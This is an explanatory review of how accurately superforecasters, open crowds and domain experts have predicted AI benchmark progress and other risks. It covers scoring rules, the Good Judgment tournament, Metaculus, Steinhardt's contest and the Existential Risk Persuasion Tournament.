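# Outside forecasters and expert institutions: accuracy on AI progress and risk, and the influence it earns

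## Where the claim that outsiders beat experts comes from, and how it is tested

An outside forecaster of artificial intelligence predicts how fast AI will advance, or how much harm it will do, without a specialist's credentials or a post in an institution with authority on the subject. Outside forecasters put probabilities on AI questions in tournaments, surveys and betting markets, and some publish long scenarios of the coming years. Many of their questions have since resolved, meaning that a known outcome has settled them under rules fixed in advance. It is now possible to check how accurate the outsiders were, and how accurate AI researchers, AI companies and governments were on similar matters.

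Much of the interest in outside forecasters comes from a claim about predicting world politics. In the early 2010s, a contest run for the US intelligence services identified volunteers who were strikingly good at this. The story spread that the best of them beat professional analysts, who could read secret material, by about 30%. There is good evidence for the volunteers' skill, but the 30% figure is less reliable than its fame suggests. Neither finding settles whether outsiders predict AI progress and risk better than experts do.

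### Who the outsiders are, and who they are up against

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven forecasting record, mostly in geopolitics. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and the company behind it then added them to the pool. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which includes no test of AI knowledge.

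On an open-crowd platform such as Metaculus, anybody can register and post a probability, and the site combines the answers. Independent AI forecasters specialise in predicting AI but work outside the AI companies, government and established academic posts. Some of them may know the subject as well as a researcher does, but they usually start without a scored record, whereas superforecasters have that record and may know little about AI. A win for either of these two groups is therefore poor evidence that the other is accurate.

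Outsiders are compared with domain experts, people chosen for their published work or professional standing. Studies differ widely in whom they count as an expert. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including top-cited machine-learning scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at the leading AI companies, while other researchers have accepted anyone with the right job title. AI companies and official bodies also sometimes issue institutional forecasts, which are dated predictions that outsiders can check.

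### Keeping score

Nobody can score a prediction that lacks a number and a date. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% chance to a 90% one. A forecaster whose prediction looks wrong can also always reply that the event nearly happened or is still on its way. Even so, intelligence analysts often avoid numerical estimates, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

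Once there is a number, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$(p-o)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25. Some researchers add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

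The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.69. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. As the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, the Brier score levels off at 1, while the log score grows without limit.

Under either rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. With the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$ expects a score of $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$. The derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected score is lowest when $p=q$.

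The two scores can rank forecasters differently. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each answer three yes-or-no questions about AI. Ana gives yes a 95% chance on all three, while Ben gives it 60%, 60% and 80%. The first two events happen and the third does not.

| Question | Outcome | Ana says | Ben says | Ana's Brier | Ben's Brier | Ana's log | Ben's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a set maths score by December | Yes | 95% | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
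| A company releases a new model by June | Yes | 95% | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| A national AI law passes by December | No | 95% | 80% | 0.9025 | 0.64 | 3.00 | 1.61 |
| Mean | | | | **0.30** | **0.32** | **1.03** | **0.88** |

Ana wins on the Brier score and Ben wins on the log score. Her near-certainty about the first two events saves her a lot, and under the Brier rule her one bad miss is not hugely worse than his. Under the log rule it costs almost twice as much. Which ranking matters depends on the use: if somebody is going to bet the house on a 95% forecast, the log score is closer to what they care about. (Both of them also lose to a person who answers 50% three times, which mostly goes to show how little three questions can establish.)

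Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Calibration takes many questions to measure, and it is not enough by itself. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

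Researchers usually compare groups rather than individuals, so they combine each group's forecasts into one. They commonly use the median, which is the middle answer when the forecasts are put in order. If five people say 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90%, the median is 20% and the average is 31%, because the outlier raises the average much more than the median. Either way, the combined forecast tends to beat the typical member's because individual errors partly cancel. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) adds that errors cancel less when people err in the same direction. The median of three hundred people therefore has an advantage over any lone expert, apart from any difference in skill.

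Finally, human forecasts are compared with two mechanical ones. "No change" assumes that the future value equals today's, and trend extrapolation continues the recent rate of change. If the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems) rose from 40% to 55% over the past year, the no-change forecast for next year is 55% and a straight-line trend gives 70%. A group that is less accurate than the better of these has added nothing by its judgement, even if it beat another group of people. Trend extrapolation is a fair comparison only if someone chooses the stretch of past data and the shape of the line before the outcome is known.

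### From Tetlock's experts to the IARPA tournament

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock had noticed eminent analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what "expert" could mean in that case. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war. The experts were overconfident and had trouble outperforming even simple statistical models. Harford repeats the popular summary that they barely did better than dart-throwing chimps.

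The book supports weaker conclusions than people now draw from it. Tetlock and colleagues later stressed that he had not designed the study to get the experts' best performance. He promised them anonymity to get them to take part, so they had nothing to gain or lose publicly from their forecasts. He also found that "foxes", the experts who were comfortable leaving a question open, outperformed "hedgehogs", who wanted to settle it.

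Tetlock's 2005 study included no skilled amateurs. It compared area specialists with people he called "dilettantes", and many readers, including the forecasting researcher Gavin Leech, remembered it as showing that top generalists matched the experts. Leech checked the study again after co-writing *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of every study the team could find on the subject. He found that the dilettantes were also experts with doctorates, answering questions outside their own area. This definition appears only in the last appendix. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. The study therefore showed that specialists have little advantage over specialists in neighbouring areas, which does not establish that amateurs beat experts.

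The claim that amateurs beat experts comes from IARPA's forecasting tournament. IARPA wanted a way to track the accuracy of the forecasts that analysts make routinely, though often covertly. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes five university-based research groups competing to collect and combine the most accurate probabilities. The contest ran for four seasons of roughly nine months each. The intelligence services set the questions, more than 200 in the first two years, on subjects such as the price of Brent crude, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Forecasters could update their forecasts as news came in, and the organisers averaged Brier scores over time, which rewarded forecasters for being right early.

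The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others, won. Its best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. Their Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, were 60% lower than the score for the plain average of forecasts from a control group who worked alone without training, and 40% lower than the scores of the other research teams.

The project assigned its volunteers at random to different working conditions, which let researchers estimate how much different factors contributed to its win. Tetlock and colleagues attribute a gain of about 10% to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, about 10% to a short training in avoiding common biases, and about 10% to letting people work in teams or trade in prediction markets. The largest gain, 35% over a plain average, came from using better statistical methods to combine the forecasts after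 the volunteers had finished their work. They measured each gain against its own comparison group, so the figures can't be added together.

The argument over the analysts depends on one part of that statistical method. The project "extremised" its combined forecasts, pushing them away from 50%. Suppose many people each say 70%, based on somewhat different evidence. Someone who had all the evidence would be surer than any one of them, so 70% is too close to 50% for the group's forecast. The algorithm averages the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and multiplies the result by a coefficient above 1 that the researchers fit to past data. With a coefficient of 2 (an invented value), odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, which raises the forecast from 70% to 84%.

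Each year the project also put the top 2% of its forecasters, the superforecasters, in elite teams, with five teams of twelve in the second year. Experts the project consulted disagreed about whether this was wise. The sceptics reasonably objected that if the top scorers had been lucky, their results would fall back towards the average the following year. Their results did not fall back, and in the second year the superforecasters' averaged forecasts beat the target that IARPA had set for the fourth.

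The cause of the superforecasters' accuracy is somewhat uncertain because they also received a flattering title and unusually good colleagues. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they do not know how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same treatment. Atanasov and colleagues partly answered this question with data from the fourth season, when elite and ordinary volunteers both worked in two systems: prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and polls, where teams state probabilities and an algorithm combines them. The elite crowds were more accurate in both systems, although the ordinary crowds were three times as large. Accuracy did not differ significantly between markets and polls. A high rank in a market also predicted later success in a poll about as well as a high rank in a poll did.

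So picking forecasters by their record works, at least in geopolitics, and on more than one platform. But these comparisons were only among volunteers, so they don't show how the volunteers would have done against professionals.

### The 30% figure

The famous 30% figure was first published on 1 November 2013, in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius. Citing a participant in the project, he wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. He gave no source for the data behind the figure, and nobody seems to know what he had seen.

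People now usually back the claim with a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager in charge of the tournament, and his colleagues. They took 139 questions from the third season that had also run on the intelligence services' internal prediction market, where analysts traded for points rather than money. The analysts' market scored 0.23 and Good Judgment's best method scored 0.15, where lower is better, a gap of 34.7%. Ignatius cannot have been reporting this result, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, note.

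The winning method, "All Surveys Logit", combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, so the result did not compare superforecasters alone with analysts. The method weighted people by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100% (extremising). A reader pointed out the mixed pool in the comments on Leech and Yagudin's review. Leech and Yagudin resisted the correction at first, with good reason, since Mellers and her co-authors had written in 2017 that superforecasters beat the analysts by roughly 30%. Good Judgment then confirmed that the comparison had included no superforecaster-only pool, and corrected its website. The older version still circulates, and Atanasov and colleagues repeat it in 2024.

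What remains is a comparison in which two things differ at once, the people and the way of combining them. Leech and Yagudin pull these apart using other results from the same study:

| How the volunteers' forecasts were combined | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm: weighted by record, then extremised | Volunteers 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About level |
| Plain average | Volunteers notably worse |

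Whether the same pool of volunteers beats, ties with or loses to the experts depends on the calculation used. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written for the think tank IFP, Leech and Yagudin put the volunteers' like-for-like advantage at 10%, which was not statistically significant. Applied to the raw scores, that figure implies that better forecasters account for about 0.02 of the 0.08 gap, and the method for the rest. Yagudin co-leads a team of competitive forecasters, so he had no obvious motive to understate the advantage.

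That split is rough, because weighting people by their past accuracy is also a way of selecting better forecasters, so some of what the table lists under arithmetic is really selection. The researchers also picked the winning algorithm from about twenty candidates after the results were in. Goldstein answered that objection well by pointing out that several of the others came within 2% of the winner.

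Further evidence from Good Judgment favours the superforecasters. In the fourth season they had a prediction market to themselves, and it did about as well as All Surveys Logit on the same questions. If All Surveys Logit was 34.7% better than the analysts' market the year before, superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts on a similar platform. This inference is reasonable, but it combines results from two years with different questions, and it relies on a finding of "no significant difference", which can simply mean too little data. Tetlock described similar margins in remarks that AI Impacts collected in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. He put the lead over the analysts' market at 25 or 30%, about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market.

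The missing experiment is to run the analysts' individual forecasts through the same algorithm and measure how much of the gap remains. Goldstein and his colleagues had data only from the analysts' market, and much of the underlying material is classified.

The analysts in that market may not have been experts on the questions they answered. Analysts specialise, and Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, imagined an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. Analysts chose which questions to answer, and it is not clear whether they kept to their own field or treated the market as a break from it. Market forecasts also differ from the written reports that analysts ordinarily produce. Stastny and Lehner tried to compare the two by having five analysts read reports and estimate the probabilities that the wording implied. Mandel (2019), in a commentary entitled *Too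 soon to tell*, objected to their conclusion that the market was better. The average scores for the readers' estimates and for their own private forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, so the study may have measured the readers' accuracy instead of the reports'.

The best test Leech and Yagudin could find of skilled generalists against real specialists was unpublished work on infectious disease. Across 217 questions, experienced forecasters were about 3% better than the average of the experts, and people who were both did best. The experts had volunteered for a forecasting project, so they may have been better at it than their colleagues, which would have reduced the forecasters' lead. Even so, a 3% lead is far below 30%. Leech and Yagudin are 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public, 95% confident that they beat simple models, and largely agnostic about whether they beat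 experts. On machine learning, they lean slightly towards the experts. They thought knowledge of the field might bring significant returns there, though they gave this only 40%.

### A contrary case: COVID-19

In April 2020, with Britain a few weeks into its first lockdown, three Cambridge researchers asked 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the public how bad the pandemic would be by the end of the year. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) report the results in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* They counted as an expert any epidemiologist, statistician, mathematical modeller, virologist or clinician who answered a call on social media. Because some of the public had plainly struggled with the instructions, the main comparison used the quarter who did best on a test of numeracy. These are the median answers:

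| By 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

The experts were closest on all four questions, though their median forecast for deaths was less than half the true figure. Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so a well-calibrated person's ranges should contain three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, the numerate public's 0.7 and the whole public's 0.5. Every group was overconfident, but the experts were much less so than the others.

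This counts against outsiders less than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the members of the public had no forecasting practice, feedback or track record, and Recchia and colleagues say outright that they would not expect untrained experts to beat a large group of practised amateurs. Second, the four questions are close to being two. The researchers calculated the number of infections by dividing deaths by an estimated fatality rate. That same estimate was the answer to the fourth question and, adjusted for the ages of the world's population, to the third. An expert who had read the early papers on fatality rates therefore had a good start on most of the survey. That knowledge is a real advantage of expertise, but the survey counted it several times.

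Results are mixed where practised amateurs and disease experts answered the same questions. Recchia and colleagues cite one report in which the Metaculus crowd seems to have outperformed infectious-disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. They also describe a survey from early May 2020 on US COVID-19 deaths by the end of that year. The experts' median forecast was 256,000 and the Metaculus median was 197,000, so the experts were closer to the eventual count of 379,705. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three studies that compared human forecasters with mathematical models. Humans tended to predict cases better than the models did, but in the two studies on COVID-19, the combined model forecasts predicted deaths better than the combined human forecasts.

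### What a fair comparison needs

Most of the problems in these cases come from comparing groups that differed in several ways at once. A fair comparison first requires that the groups answer the same questions. Harford gives a current example of how easy this is to get wrong. ForecastBench, a running contest between people and AI systems, rates the typical superforecaster at 68.9 on its index of accuracy and the best specialised AI forecasters at 68.8. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones today. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but by its own account the adjustment grows less reliable over time.

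Both groups also need to answer on the same date. A forecaster who answers three months later has three more months of news, which can be decisive when a single new model may settle a question. Their forecasts need to be aggregated in the same way, with roughly the same number of people in each pool. Otherwise the comparison repeats the mistake made with the analysts' market and credits people with what an algorithm did. The groups should also put in similar effort. In the survey by Murphy and colleagues, 47% of the superforecasters' written explanations ran past 100 words, against 25% of the experts'. Superforecasters may be trying harder, and a busy professor's hurried answer measures only what the professor can do in a few minutes.

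The last requirement, that the outcomes not all depend on one event, is the hardest to meet, and stories about forecasting tend to fail it. One of the earliest warnings about COVID-19 came from an anonymous Metaculus user, while many public health experts were playing the risk down. Two years later, US intelligence was calling the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "very high" well before Metaculus users put it above 50%, in mid-February 2022. Leech and Yagudin report both episodes. Anyone judging from just one of them would form a firm view of whom to trust, and the other episode would suggest the opposite.

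Adding questions does not cure this if the questions move together. Suppose two groups answer $n$ questions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the gaps in their scores on any two of them. The average gap then carries only as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions would. With forty questions and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about three.

AI forecasting is unusually exposed to this problem. One strong generation of models can raise a dozen benchmark scores in the same year, along with investment and adoption. A group that merely leans optimistic will then win on all of those questions, and a pessimistic group will win if the generation disappoints. The largest questions have not resolved yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under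 human direction, lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The forecasts that can be scored so far are mostly near-term, such as those that superforecasters and AI specialists both made on benchmark questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022.

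## Tournaments on AI benchmarks, 2019 to 2025

Contests before the XPT had also rewarded accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks. Metaculus, the open-crowd platform, ran one for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, organised another in 2021. Their published results stop in mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out. Forecasters in both contests underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. At least one XPT participant knew this and tried to allow for it, but the XPT's forecasts were still too low.

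### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned the Metaculus forecasts on 111 questions, with prize money for accuracy and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto published it on Open Philanthropy's website, but he said the conclusions were his own and warned that nobody else had checked them thoroughly.

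The questions covered the best scores on benchmarks, computing power (such as how much calculation a dollar's worth of graphics chip could do), the number of new papers in a branch of machine learning, and economic matters such as the market value of technology companies.

For each question, Metaculus combined the crowd's answers into a probability distribution, and Prieto checked where the true value fell in it. If the crowd gives a 90% chance that a benchmark score will be below 80%, and the score is exactly 80%, the outcome is at the 90th percentile of the forecast. A single result like this is weak evidence of bias, but over many questions, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each ten-percentile band of an unbiased crowd's forecasts. If the outcomes bunch near the top, the crowd's forecasts were generally too low.

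Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 questions, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though this could easily be chance.

Prieto offers one interpretation of these results, that AI advanced quickly on tests while the rest of the world took less notice than expected, but also gives good reasons to doubt it. Some of the computing questions were about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and sometimes have no graphics chips. The number of papers in a six-month window may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. The crowd was too pessimistic on the benchmark questions, which measured AI progress more directly than the others.

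The tournament crowd was also not very accurate. For questions with a numerical answer, Metaculus reverses the log score so that higher is better. A forecaster with no idea of the answer, who spread probability evenly over the whole permitted range, would score zero. The crowd averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on the site. On about three in ten questions, it scored zero or less.

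Prieto could not tell whether the questions were unusually hard or the forecasters unusually careless. Between 25 and 100 people answered each question, and their number did not correlate with the score. Papers appearing the day before the deadline did not explain the large misses either. When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to be far too optimistic, with outcomes falling below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th.

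Forecasters did better in an earlier, smaller Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020. They were a mix of the site's top performers and AI safety specialists, and they averaged 1.77 on the same scale and showed no bias. This does not establish that the choice of forecasters made the difference, because only 11 of the resolved questions had numerical answers and the later crowd answered different questions.

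### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group asked for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best remembered are MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems without multiple-choice options, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The third tested whether a system could recognise what was happening in a video, and the fourth tested whether it could still recognise pictures altered to fool it.

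The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. There were 60 to 70 of them and the prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, which works out at about $80 each for four years of predictions. Some of them may not have tried very hard. These are their forecasts for the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
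| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH result was four times the forecast. The results on both MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability ranges. AI did worse than they expected only on the benchmark of altered pictures.

The forecasters were somewhat unlucky with the timing. The record on MATH was about 7% until the day the question resolved, when Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. A day earlier, their forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. But they had also predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, and Minerva almost reached the 2025 figure on the first of the four dates.

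Samotsvety, a better-paid team of forecasters, was also surprised. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for its forecast, choosing the team for its good record and particular interest in AI. The score of 50.3% in 2022 was already at roughly the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt thought at the time that AI researchers would have done worse than the forecasters. The Hypermind forecasts for MATH had struck him in 2021 as surprisingly high, and his impression was that most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did. None of them had written down a number, however, and he was relying on hallway conversations (*AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt, 2023).

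In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following year, with his reasons, in a post called *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. On 30 June 2023 the highest scores to date were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts on the day he registered his were similar but a little higher, and he judged that the crowd did slightly better than he did.

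Hypermind's forecasters did worst, although they had an extra month of news and could read Steinhardt's post. Their range for MATH contained the result, but the MMLU result was far above anything they had thought likely. Their median for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt wrote his post, and he pointed out that just combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74%.

Steinhardt graded his own forecasts, and on only two questions. He partly made up for this by checking his reasoning as well as his numbers. Before the outcome was known, he had listed improvements that might raise the MATH score, and most of them happened. He had overlooked that developers would train bigger models on more data, and that a new system might be worse than the previous record-holder in some respects. He was right for mostly the right reasons, which is better evidence of skill than two good percentiles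 alone.

His success doesn't show that AI researchers in general had become good at forecasting. He suspected that experts who register a forecast are more likely to be right than those who don't. He also thought that effort mattered, since a researcher who has to write down a probability, with even a little money at stake, thinks harder than one chatting in a hallway.

One Hypermind participant blamed the results on the other traders' lack of information and on a clumsy interface, which he remembered limiting how wide a range people could enter in the first year. He had refused to forecast MMLU because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. A few insiders may therefore have known the answer while outsiders were still estimating it.

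The wording of the rules could also matter more than skill. Soon after the 2023 deadline, researchers reached 84.3% on MATH by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Steinhardt's readers disagreed about whether to count such a score in later rounds, a choice that made a difference of nearly fifteen points, because many of the competitions the problems came from ban calculators.

### How the XPT worked

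The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022, and this time superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions. There were 169 participants. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), a post co-written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute's 2025 accuracy report gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and is probably right because it is the later and fuller account. The experts typically worked in universities, research laboratories or think tanks, on subjects including AI, nuclear war and biological risks.

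*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first answered 59 headline questions alone, which the institute divides into 172 for scoring. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups to debate their answers. Finally, they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could debate again and revise their answers.

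The institute promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. Answers to the questions about 2100 will come too late for that, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) by randomly assigning forecasters either to predict one another or to predict real outcomes under an ordinary scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate.

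The obvious weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards forecasters for a mistake they all share. The short-run questions largely avoid this problem because their prizes depend on what actually happens. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments, hoping that the two sides would persuade each other. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views, and that the specialists remained more worried about the long-run threats, above all AI.

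The XPT avoided several faults of earlier comparisons between generalists and experts by having both groups answer the same questions over the same months, under the same incentives. But the participants did not all start with the same news. Minerva appeared close to the deadline for first-round forecasts, and many superforecasters seem to have missed it. Their first forecast for MATH gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just scored 50%. The AI experts did not make this mistake, but Steinhardt suggests this may be only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

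The superforecasters later raised their estimates. One XPT participant cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

### The AI questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

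| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four percentages measure how likely each group thought it was that progress would be at least this fast. On the first three questions, participants forecast a range of possible scores. The institute calls each percentage the probability assigned to the achieved outcome, which on a continuous scale only makes sense as the chance of that score or a higher one. On the fourth question, participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so the percentage is the chance they gave to AI winning by the year it did.

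A well-calibrated forecaster should average about 50% on this measure over many questions, because half of all outcomes should beat the median forecast. By that standard, the experts were almost exactly right on QuALITY and moderately too low on MATH and MMLU. A surprise as large as the experts' on MMLU should happen on one question in four, and one as large as the superforecasters' on about one in fourteen. The superforecasters were surprised almost as much on MATH.

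Both groups did badly on the Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. To see how badly, take the forecasts as answers to a yes-or-no question about gold by July 2025:

| Rule | Calculation for superforecasters | Score | Calculation for experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $(0.023-1)^2$ | 0.95 | $(0.086-1)^2$ | 0.84 |
| Log | $-\ln 0.023$ | 3.8 | $-\ln 0.086$ | 2.5 |

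Lower scores are better in both rows. Under the Brier rule, the two groups look about equally wrong. The log rule separates them more, because the experts gave the event almost four times the probability the superforecasters did. Neither score is entirely fair, since the date in the question comes from the event itself. If the organisers had asked in 2022 about gold by 2030, both groups would have looked better.

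AI systems improved on their 2025 Olympiad result the next year. The systems that reached gold level in 2025 all failed on the sixth problem, which is typically the hardest. In 2026 several systems got full marks, as *Hurtling through 2026* records.

### Why the experts' lead on AI disappears from the overall result

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own field. The institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile of individual scores. The gap was not statistically significant.

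This is compatible with experts being more accurate on AI benchmarks, partly because so few questions were about them. For example, if experts did one standard deviation better on each of the four benchmark questions in the table (an invented figure), doing just 0.12 standard deviations worse on each of the other 34 would erase their overall lead. Many of those 34 were also about unlikely events that did not happen. Nearly everyone who thought the events unlikely scored well, so these questions did little to separate the groups.

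The experts were also further from the truth on clean technology:

| Outcome in 2024 | Result | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Both groups expected too much progress in clean technology, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. If the institute counted only specialists in each subject, the experts in the right-hand column were mostly not the AI experts in the earlier table. In both fields, the specialists predicted faster progress than the generalists, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in clean technology.

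That makes the expert lead on AI harder to interpret. The AI experts may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed, or specialists may generally expect a lot of progress in their own field, and AI happened to be a field where it occurred. Four questions can't settle this, especially since all of them depended on the same surge in language models. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions.

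The earlier contests give some support to the first explanation. Steinhardt, an AI researcher, did well on MATH and MMLU in 2023, while Hypermind's forecasters did badly on MMLU. But the Metaculus crowd, which anyone could join, did at least as well as Steinhardt. Outsiders as a class were not bad at predicting benchmarks in that round, and Hypermind and Metaculus differed more from each other than Metaculus did from Steinhardt.

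### Did the XPT experts know about machine learning?

Some critics think the XPT was not a proper test of AI expertise. One superforecaster who took part wrote that he hadn't noticed anybody with substantial knowledge of machine learning. As far as he could tell, the institute had picked its experts for respectable publications on some catastrophic risk. He also wrote that many of the superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

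In Hadshar's account of the tournament, "domain experts" on an AI question means AI specialists only, with a separate line for experts of every kind. If the institute kept that definition in 2025, the table of AI outcomes already compares AI specialists with superforecasters. This objection would be very damaging if nuclear and biological experts had been counted as "experts" on the AI questions. Steinhardt also compared the AI experts alone with the superforecasters in 2023, before the questions had resolved. Using newer Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the actual outcomes, he too put the AI experts ahead.

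Metaculus at that point gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score in 2024 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, which they had thought only 5% likely, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts' 95th percentile. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%, respectively. By this test, both groups had been too sure that scores would stay low, especially the superforecasters. Steinhardt's median for MATH in 2024 was about 80%, almost the same as the AI experts', but he gave a higher probability to a very high score. He attributed this to practice at calibration, which would be an argument for training experts to forecast instead of replacing them.

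Part of the objection still holds. An AI specialist in the XPT might have published on the risks or governance of AI without ever training a model. The sample of specialists was also small. At least 23 took part, based on the number who answered a survey at the end, but only nine gave a date for the arrival of advanced AI, and only five answered a question about artificial general intelligence. About thirty superforecasters answered each of those two questions. If similarly few specialists answered the benchmark questions, replacing a few of them could change the expert figures in the table a good deal.

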